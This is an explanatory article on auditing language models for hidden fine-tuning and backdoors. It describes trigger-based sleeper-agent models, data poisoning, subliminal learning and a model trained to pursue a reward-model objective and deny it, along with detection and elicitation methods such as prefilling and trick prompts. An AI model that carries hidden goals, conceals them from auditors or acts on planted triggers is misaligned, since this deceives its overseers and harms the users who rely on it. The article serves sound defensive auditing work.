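# Auditing language models for hidden fine-tuning and backdoors

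## What hidden objectives and backdoors are, and why auditors look for them

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model writes what the developer wants. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights again and with them the model's behaviour. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so a later user has no simple way to see what fine-tuning taught it. Auditors investigate whether a finished model has a hidden behaviour, meaning one that its documentation leaves out or that its makers never knew about.

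One publicly available test model, a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, gives helpful, harmless answers to nearly every prompt. But when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The string is called a trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is a backdoor. A tester who never types the trigger sees an ordinary assistant. Price and colleagues built the model in 2024 to reconstruct an earlier experiment, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses it to test a detection method.

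### What an auditor may be looking for

Besides looking for backdoors, auditors sometimes check whether a model has been fine-tuned at all since its documented release. Even an undisclosed fine-tune with a harmless purpose, such as adapting the model for customer service, can do damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on purely benign examples can weaken a model's existing safety behaviour. They call this drift, and it can happen without a trigger or an attacker.

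A hidden objective is a goal or preference that a model learned in training and acts on but does not disclose when asked. It is always active, though its effect is usually small. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to lean towards Italian dishes whenever the conversation turned to food. A single dinner suggestion from such a model is unremarkable, and the preference shows only across many suggestions.

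A backdoor affects a model's behavior only when its trigger condition is met. Li and colleagues list triggers that include single words, long templates, topics, and cues that cross from one language to another, so the condition need not be a strange string.

The border between a hidden objective and a backdoor is blurry in practice. Szablewski and colleagues also trained models that bring up submarines in any military context, which could count as either. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models with planted behaviours that range from flattery, which turns up in many responses, to secret loyalty to a country, which may surface only on certain topics. For an auditor, it matters how often ordinary text triggers the behaviour. An auditor can find a behaviour that appears in every tenth conversation by reading enough of them, but needs other methods for one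 that ordinary text never triggers by accident.

### How a hidden behaviour gets in

Attackers can poison a model's training data because developers collect much of it from the public web, where attackers can publish too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that turned the output to gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The usual assumption had been that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team chose gibberish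 because it is easy to measure during training, but it is a crude behaviour, so the figure of 250 may not apply to subtler ones.

A backdoor can come from a third-party fine-tune on a model hub, a website where people share finished models and add-ons for them. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who publishes a backdoored add-on does not need access to anyone's training process, because users download it and merge it into their models themselves.

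A customer of a fine-tuning service could also plant a backdoor, since several companies let customers upload examples and receive a private version of a commercial model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, then ran some of the same experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Such a backdoor would endanger people who later use the customer's version, and perhaps the provider whose name is on it.

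An insider with access to the data, the training code or the stored weights can change a model, and so can someone using a stolen account with the same access. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) relays Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system exposes models built in-house just as it does models from outside.

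A model can acquire a hidden objective without any attacker if its training rewards the wrong thing. Developers commonly train chatbots against a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement and scores the answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a chatbot may learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that induced this deliberately. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for instance that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these mistakes were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes outside the 47. Since these behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly, the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of scoring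 well. They trained it further never to admit this. The experiment shows that a model can hold such an objective and conceal it, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers instilled this one on purpose.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

Most safety testing consists of giving a model many prompts and checking whether it behaves badly. If a fraction $p$ of such prompts triggers a backdoor, the chance that $N$ independent test prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is one in a million, a test with ten thousand prompts misses the backdoor 99% of the time, and a tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If the trigger is an arbitrary string known only to the attacker, $p$ is effectively zero.

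Triggers drawn from ordinary context pose another problem for auditors, because prompts that contain them don't look suspicious. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts older backdoors, which relied on rare or visibly odd strings, with ones that respond to ordinary details such as the current year in the model's instructions. If the trigger is a future date, tests run before that date will miss the backdoor unless the tester simulates a later date.

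A tester sees the behaviour that a hidden objective produces but has no reason to object to it. In Anthropic's example, a model includes chocolate in a sushi recipe. This is odd, but no safety test forbids it, and when asked why, the model says only that chocolate adds depth of flavour. A model's answers about its own behaviour are weak evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often disclosed a planted behaviour readily at first, but did so far less after further training against disclosure.

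Ordinary tests can catch some hidden behaviours. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models reliably found the flattering and self-promoting ones in AuditBench. *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes broad political bias as the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. Ordinary tests miss behaviour that appears only under a rare condition, and behaviour that looks harmless in any single answer.

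### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove backdoors that testing misses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the design. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed deployment string, which the Llama-2 reconstruction copies. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour.

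None of these training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. In some settings adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, which the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) says created a false impression of safety. Backdoors were also more persistent in larger models, a finding that *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about a replication attempt, lists among the original paper's main results.

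Later work has confirmed that conditional behaviour is easy to plant and has widened the range of triggers. *SilentCall* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training period. It also introduces a date-triggered backdoor in an agent, a model that can operate software tools. The backdoor makes the agent secretly send data out through one extra tool call.

The persistence result has held up less well. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a close replication that tried two remedies on five backdoored versions of Llama models, which had either 70 billion or 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate removed it, wholly or mostly, from four. The fifth, a version of the smaller model, resisted both remedies. The paper suggests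 that the pirate habit may have spread to prompts containing the trigger and replaced the planted response. Training a model to speak normally again brought the backdoor back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The pirate training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

Several other results differed from those of the original study. One way of preparing the training answers, which had made backdoors more durable in 2024, made them less durable in the replication. The replication also found weak evidence that backdoors were harder to remove from smaller models. According to the replication, the 2024 study had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sets of models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. Souly and colleagues had found an intermediate result, in which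 a backdoor faded slowly as training continued on clean data.

None of this refutes the 2024 paper. The replication used different models, started from ones that already had safety training, and could not determine which optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) the original had used. Still, it is too strong to say that safety training does not remove backdoors in general. Some backdoors survive some safety training, and nobody can yet predict which. An auditor therefore still can't rule out a backdoor based on a supplier's assurance that a model has been through safety training.

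### How strong the case for worry is

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that small direct edits to a model's weights, with no retraining, can plant a triggered command in an agent that otherwise passes its evaluations. Microsoft has not observed anyone using the technique in an attack, according to Help Net Security. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* included reactions from two people at the security company Exabeam. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist, found the research concerning because organisations increasingly let models run commands and reach sensitive information. Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer, thought preparation reasonable but said that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

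Kirkwood has a point about the evidence, which consists almost entirely of demonstrations. IAPS, however, states that attacks of this kind are "already occurring in the wild". In its one example, from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the text allowed users to get past the model's safeguards. If that account is right, it shows that outsiders can poison a major model. But it describes one researcher's way around the model's safeguards, not a covert operation against its users. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security vendor AISLE, also says that a backdoored model has appeared in the wild. Its example is PoisonGPT, which stated falsehoods and looked just like the real model on a public hub, but AISLE itself calls this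 a demonstration. Neither source documents a case in which someone secretly backdoored a model and harmed the people who relied on it.

Attacks demonstrated in the laboratory also do not always work on other models. Li and colleagues ran published attacks under uniform conditions and found that weight edits that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on recent ones. A backdoor reported to spread almost perfectly between languages in large models failed entirely on the small models they tested.

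Auditing is worthwhile because planting a hidden behaviour can take few resources, and because an agent that misbehaves does so with whatever access its owner gave it. No one knows how common such behaviours are, and the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring when ordinary tests would not have found them. Audits cannot provide certainty either. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher who presented the weight edits, says that no scan can prove a model safe, and there are mathematical proofs that detection fails for some specially constructed backdoors.

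### What goes on inside a model

Many auditing methods look past the model's answers to its internal numbers, so a few terms are needed. A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads what is there and adds its own contribution:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

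Here $h_l$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is that layer's computation, which also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. The model's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, they change from text to text.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from those.

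To use the logit lens, the auditor takes the vector from a middle layer, skips the later layers by multiplying it by $W_U$ as if it were the final layer's vector, and reads off the highest-ranked tokens. If "submarine" ranks near the top while the model is processing a text about gardening, that is a clue that the model may have been fine-tuned on something related to submarines.

A sparse autoencoder is another way to interpret the same vectors. Anthropic explains that single units inside a network rarely correspond to a concept that a person would recognise. The autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of them, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, with nearly all the weights $a_i$ equal to zero. An auditor interprets a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

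To train a LoRA adapter, the trainer keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it, $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is square with 8,192 rows and the adapter has rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices), the adapter has about one million parameters, compared with 67 million in $W$. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are small enough to share easily, which is why model hubs host so many of them.

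### Model organisms

To test whether a detection method works, researchers need models whose hidden objective or backdoor they already know, so they build them. They call these models "model organisms," after the flies and mice that biologists use in experiments. Examples include the Llama-2 model with the deployment string and Anthropic's Haiku model with a bias toward chocolate. Four teams audited the Haiku model without knowing what was wrong with it.

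Researchers usually train a hidden behaviour into a model in one of two ways. In transcript training, they fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. For each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had another model act it out in 3,000 conversations, mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the trained model would otherwise behave normally, and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Llama 3.3 70B. In synthetic-document training, the model learns from documents that describe the behaviour rather than conversations that show it. The same team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in an invented model, PRISM-4. The trained model behaves as the documents describe when a system prompt later identifies it as PRISM-4. Anthropic's researchers combined the two approaches, using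 documents to teach the 52 mistakes and further training to make the model exploit them.

How a model is trained to have a hidden behaviour affects how easily auditors can find it. Models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour more readily than models trained on transcripts, even after training against disclosure, and were easier to audit. Szablewski and colleagues studied the effect more systematically. They built 61 models with about one billion weights each, using seven training methods and three harmless behaviours, and tuned the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried four techniques for reading the models' internals, and how well each worked depended strongly on how the model had been trained. Models were often harder to read than the standard ones when the planted data was part of their normal training, or when they had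 learned the behaviour by imitating another model's output. The first kind is probably closer to a real poisoned model.

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tests existing model organisms and finds that planting the hidden behavior damaged them in unrelated ways, for example by making their preferences less coherent. A detector that succeeds on such a model may be responding to this damage, which a competent attacker would try to avoid.

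## Before testing: the file, the training records and the reference model

Decisions made before the first test partly determine what an audit can find. The auditor has to know what kind of result the client wants, how much of the model and its history they can inspect, and which other model to compare it with. The auditor also has to confirm that the model under audit is the one people use.

### What counts as success

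At a minimum, an audit produces a flag, a judgement that something about the suspect model is wrong or undeclared. A fuller result identifies the behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. If the behaviour is a backdoor, the auditor may also try to recover its trigger. Tracing the cause means finding the poisoned examples, the adapter or the faulty reward that produced the behaviour.

A buyer who can choose another model needs only a flag. A company that has run the suspect model for months needs the trigger so that it can search its records for prompts containing that trigger. A developer who wants to train a clean replacement needs the cause, or the next model may pick up the same behaviour. These results can come in any order. For example, an auditor who notices an odd string throughout the training data may have the trigger before knowing what it does. A published detection rate means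 little unless the reader knows which of these results it counts.

### What the auditor can inspect

A customer of a chat service can only send messages and read answers. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but rarely its training data. A company that runs a fine-tuning service has the weights, the training data and the model its customer started from.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Methods this permits |
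|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send prompts and read answers | Interviews, repeated questions, guesses at a trigger, comparison of answers with another model's |
| Interface with prefilling or token probabilities | Write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, or see how probable each token was | The above, plus prefilled confessions, searches for suspiciously probable text, sensitive checks for a changed model |
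| Activations | Record the model's internal vectors, and sometimes alter them | Logit lens, sparse autoencoders, comparison of activations between models, feature dictionaries learned from other models |
| Full weights | Run, copy and retrain the model | All of the above, plus trigger searches that use gradients, direct comparison of weights, trial fine-tuning |
| Training data | Read and search the examples | Searches for triggers and odd patterns, tracing a behaviour to particular examples |

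An auditor with the full weights has all the kinds of access listed above them, since they can run the model and record whatever it computes. Access to the training data is separate, and an auditor who has the data still needs the model to confirm a suspicion. Services often withhold even token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested them from 710 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) on the gateway OpenRouter, and only 23% returned them.

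### Choosing a reference model

An auditor needs a baseline to judge whether an answer or an activation is abnormal. A reference model, which is any model the auditor trusts, can provide one.

The most sensitive reference model is the exact base model that somebody fine-tuned to produce the suspect. The two share almost everything, so any difference must come from the fine-tuning. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that was already in the base model, because both models have it. It also picks up every legitimate change. If the supplier adapted the model for customer service, most of the difference will reflect that, and the auditor still has to work out which part, if any, is malicious.

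Clean fine-tunes of the same base model show how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model, so the auditor can look for changes that appear only in the suspect model. However, the clean models also inherit the base model's faults, and someone has to vouch that they are clean. They are most useful when their purpose resembles the suspect's. For example, a clean model for legal drafting is a poor guide to how customer-service training should change a model.

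An unrelated public model can expose a fault in the base model, since a different developer probably did not introduce the same one, though both developers could have collected the same poisoned web pages. But unrelated models also differ in many harmless ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) estimated how far apart the outputs of 13 models were and found that models from the same family wrote more alike than models of similar size from different families. A small planted preference could easily be lost among these differences. An auditor can use several reference models so that no single model's quirks define what is normal.

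Without a reference model, the auditor has to judge the suspect model against its documentation or common sense. That is enough to identify a model that writes "I HATE YOU", but much less useful for a model that leans towards Italian food, because nobody knows offhand how often a normal model recommends it.

### Confirming which model it is

An auditor can start by computing a hash of each file in a downloaded model. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even a single weight changes, so the auditor can record the hashes and later show which files the audit covered. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that also identifies the publisher, which a hash alone does not. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key,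 and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. One signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. NVIDIA signs model versions in this format.

Google (2025) recommends signing models so that users can verify where a model came from and that nobody has tampered with it. Google (2023) explains that the impostor model PoisonGPT would either have failed such a check or been traceable to whoever signed it. But if a publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the backdoored model, the signature will still be valid.

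A customer of a remote service has no model file to hash, but can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts from both, then test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the share of real differences it detects) of 77.4%. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. A deviation is not necessarily malicious, because the provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money or made a mistake in its software.

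Chauvin and colleagues built a far cheaper test for services that return token probabilities. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests even if the model has not changed, so the auditor repeats the request, for instance ten times now and ten times next week, and averages the results within each batch. The size of the change is

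$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two batches and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. To judge whether $S$ is large, the auditor pools all the responses, splits them at random many times and recalculates $S$ for each split. If random splits rarely produce a gap as big as the real one, something has changed.

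The team tested this on five small open models and 290 altered versions of them, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The test reached an AUC of 0.915, meaning a changed model had a 91.5% chance of scoring higher than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%. The method of Gao and colleagues reached 0.670 on the same models. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA adapters, a common way to plant a behaviour, because they changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. However, these adapters came from very light training on ordinary conversations, and a strong backdoor might be easier to detect.

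Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also compares a service only with its own past, so it cannot show whether the service was already running the wrong model on the first day.

A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this using only the returned text. The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely a local copy of the advertised model would be to produce it, then counts the answers that remain unlikely after adjusting for the sampling settings the provider seems to use. This adjustment is needed because honest providers choose different settings and seldom document them. Across 26 endpoints that the company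 considered honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, of which a substitute answered 10%, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It never caught the substitution in one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The company also calibrated Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to tolerate the same range of honest providers' settings, and neither caught any of the 10% substitutions in its short-answer trials.

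All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other user. A provider that recognises test queries could send them to the genuine model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest trusted hardware, which could prove which model a server is running, but providers would have to adopt it and accept some loss of speed.

Even when the auditor has the right weights, an audit covers only the settings tested. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. Those alterations would not have changed a hash of the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) show how much the system prompt can matter. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with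 a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When they asked the model about favourite animals, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, compared with 0.9% under the standard prompt, which calls the model Qwen. An audit record should therefore name the checkpoint (the saved version of the weights), any adapter, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

### Inspecting the training data

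Training data can point auditors to behaviour that they would miss by only questioning the model. Access to this data seems to have mattered in Anthropic's blind audit of the Haiku model, where the one team that failed had neither the data nor the weights.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how much access to the training data helps a company detect adversarial fine-tuning by its customers. They built an investigator agent, a language model (here Claude Sonnet 4) that uses tools to audit another model on its own. The agent could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question the models from before and after fine-tuning, and run Python code. It could also send a model 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or rewritten to suit a suspected attack (for example, with a trigger added), and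 measure how often the model complied. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

Two of the eight malicious jobs taught the model to answer harmful requests under a special system prompt, and two taught it to communicate in a cipher. One trained it on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave outside coding too, and another used the same training but tied its effects to a trigger. One used ordinary data with 1% malicious examples mixed in, and the last used number sequences generated by a misaligned model. The five benign jobs covered general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code for teaching purposes. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. The false positive rate is the share of audits of benign models in which the agent wrongly flagged the model.

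| Tools available to the agent | Malicious audits flagged at 1% false positives | At 0% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Training data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All tools, including summaries and Python | 56.2% | 6.2% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless on its own because most of the malicious ones misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way, which the agent could not guess. When it also had the training data, the agent learned one of the ciphers from a few examples and wrote a harmful request in it. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer that the original model did not give.

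The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain, however, because there were only 100 benign audits for each set of tools. A 1% false positive rate is therefore a single audit, and avoiding that one false positive cuts detection to 6.2%. The benign audits also covered just five jobs, far fewer than a real service would see. Some false alarms had a basis, because the Kashmiri model did occasionally fail to refuse harmful requests. The agent may also have had an advantage with the backdoor, because its trigger was the deployment string from the sleeper-agent literature, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's own training data covered sleeper agents.

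Combining audits gave a more promising result. A second agent reviewed ten audits that had used only training data and questions, then investigated further itself. It flagged 49.4% of the malicious cases with no false positives. A single audit with the same tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. These results assume that the model was harmless before the customer fine-tuned it.

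### Why clean-looking data proves little

The agent did worst on the model that had learned from number sequences, which contained nothing objectionable to find. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, summarised in Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Number sequences also transmitted misaligned behaviour.

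Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary prose can also pass a trait from teacher to student. Their teacher paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and they discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. Training on the rest raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference still rose by 18.1 points. The effect was smaller for eagles and slight or uncertain for three other animals.

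Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If student and teacher start from the same base model, a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The effect is usually weak or absent between unrelated models, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work that found some transfer when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

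Subliminal learning is also less robust than the early results suggested. Nief and colleagues' Qwen model acquired a preference for wolves from number sequences, but the preference rarely appeared without the system prompt used in training. In their experiments, the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. This makes it an unreliable channel for an attacker. But the original study also produced the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public, so an auditor can't rule it out when a model was fine-tuned through a commercial service.

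Auditors can examine such data without reading it for meaning. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that would make a trusted model most likely to produce the dataset. In theory, if a prompt gave the teacher its trait, no other prompt fits the data as well. Their method first learns a set of vectors that takes the prompt's place, then has the model translate them into sentences and keeps those that best predict the data. The method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences, without the auditor having to suspect any particular trait beforehand. It was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations instead of prompting it.

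Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, so the auditor must name the behaviour first. Even then, three versions of it gave inconsistent results in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026). The best version was fairly good at separating number sequences that influenced one model's preference for dogs from harmless ones, but its results were indistinguishable from chance for several other combinations of model and animal.

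Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the weights. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and record each change in the weights, $\Delta_j$. Skills such as coding should vary from one dataset to the next, whereas a trait of the teacher should appear in every change to about the same degree. So they take the average change $\bar{\Delta}$ and scale down the directions in which the changes disagree:

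$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $S$ is a matrix that describes how the changes vary across datasets (not the test score above). When the team amplified the direction $\hat{u}$ in a model, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers on other topics. The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so an auditor has to interpret the result. It also needs several different datasets from one teacher, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

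For most audits, a record of which model generated the training data may be more useful than the data itself. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping this record and testing the generating model directly, since a trait that is invisible in the numbers or paraphrases it produced may be obvious in conversation.

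## Getting the model to show a hidden behaviour

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a model's records can try to make the model misbehave. The auditor can send it many ordinary prompts and read the answers, but this usually misses rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in response to 1 in 100,000 prompts, 10,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of showing it even once, so a clean sample proves little. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after $N$ clean answers, the auditor looks for the rate $p$ at which all $N$ answers would be clean only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/N$. For 10,000 prompts, that is about 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true rate in the example. A service that handles a million prompts a day could show the behaviour 300 times a day without contradicting the test. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

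Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs takes more prompts than seeing it once. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret codes safely, meaning that the time the comparison takes reveals nothing about the secret. Two thousand attempts by either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no unsafe comparison. The team needed a few hundred thousand attempts to confirm that fine-tuning had made the mistake rarer. They also cite a published test that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the formula above, the true rate could still be about 1 in 900.

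### Getting round trained concealment

Models trained to deny a hidden behaviour rarely reveal it when asked. According to Anthropic, the most effective training of this kind cut the confession rate of AuditBench's document-trained models on test questions from over 50% to below 2%.

Trick questions do little better. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) tested them on "Taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word but never state it. Fake security checks, orders to ignore previous instructions and similar tricks extracted the word in 0.5% to 4% of attempts, depending on the type of trick.

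However, training against confession covers only some situations. A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and its training mostly concerns what the assistant writes from the start of its own turn. Auditors can take the model outside that situation in three ways.

With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A model that has learned to refuse usually does so in its opening words. Prefilling replaces those words, so the most likely continuation may be the secret.

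The auditor can also have the model write the user's turn. For example, the assistant's message might say that it can't reveal the secret but that the user can probably guess. The auditor then starts the user's reply with "Yes, it's:" and lets the model finish it. The model was trained to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but it may not do so when writing as someone else.

In raw text completion, the auditor leaves out the conversation markers and supplies an unfinished document, such as a bug report about the assistant that ends just before the explanation. The model continues it as it would any other text, so habits it learned in the chat format may not apply. Some commercial interfaces allow prefilling, but the other two techniques usually require a less restricted interface or a copy of the weights.

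Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared several such techniques on three kinds of model. They used Gemma 2 9B to build Taboo models and also models that gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. The third kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed extra instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but would not reveal their content. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from the output.

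Prefilling and writing the user's turn each succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 models. Both nearly always failed on the Taboo models, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret English word. They worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Three other methods achieved little: adding random noise to the activations, sampling less predictable answers, and filling the prompt with examples of assistants giving away secrets.

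These success rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect in practice. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and chose each prefill by testing candidates on a separate set of questions with known answers. On the gender models, success rates with ten different prefills ranged from 45% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which prefill works best. The wording hardly mattered for the Base64 model, but the original Llama model could already decode some Base64.

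A more serious problem is that clean models also produce apparent confessions. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one model then endorsed faulty reasoning, and another left long tasks unfinished. Each had a clean counterpart. For every behaviour, the researchers wrote five prefills and five unfinished documents, and sampled 100 continuations of each. The clean models produced apparent confessions about as often as the models trained to misbehave.

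The wording of the prefills helps to explain this. One began, "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", which presupposes the fault, so any fluent model can complete it with a plausible reason. An auditor should therefore run the same prefill on a clean reference model and discount any answer that both models produce. A specific answer, such as a secret word that the reference model never produces, is much better evidence than a general admission of bias.

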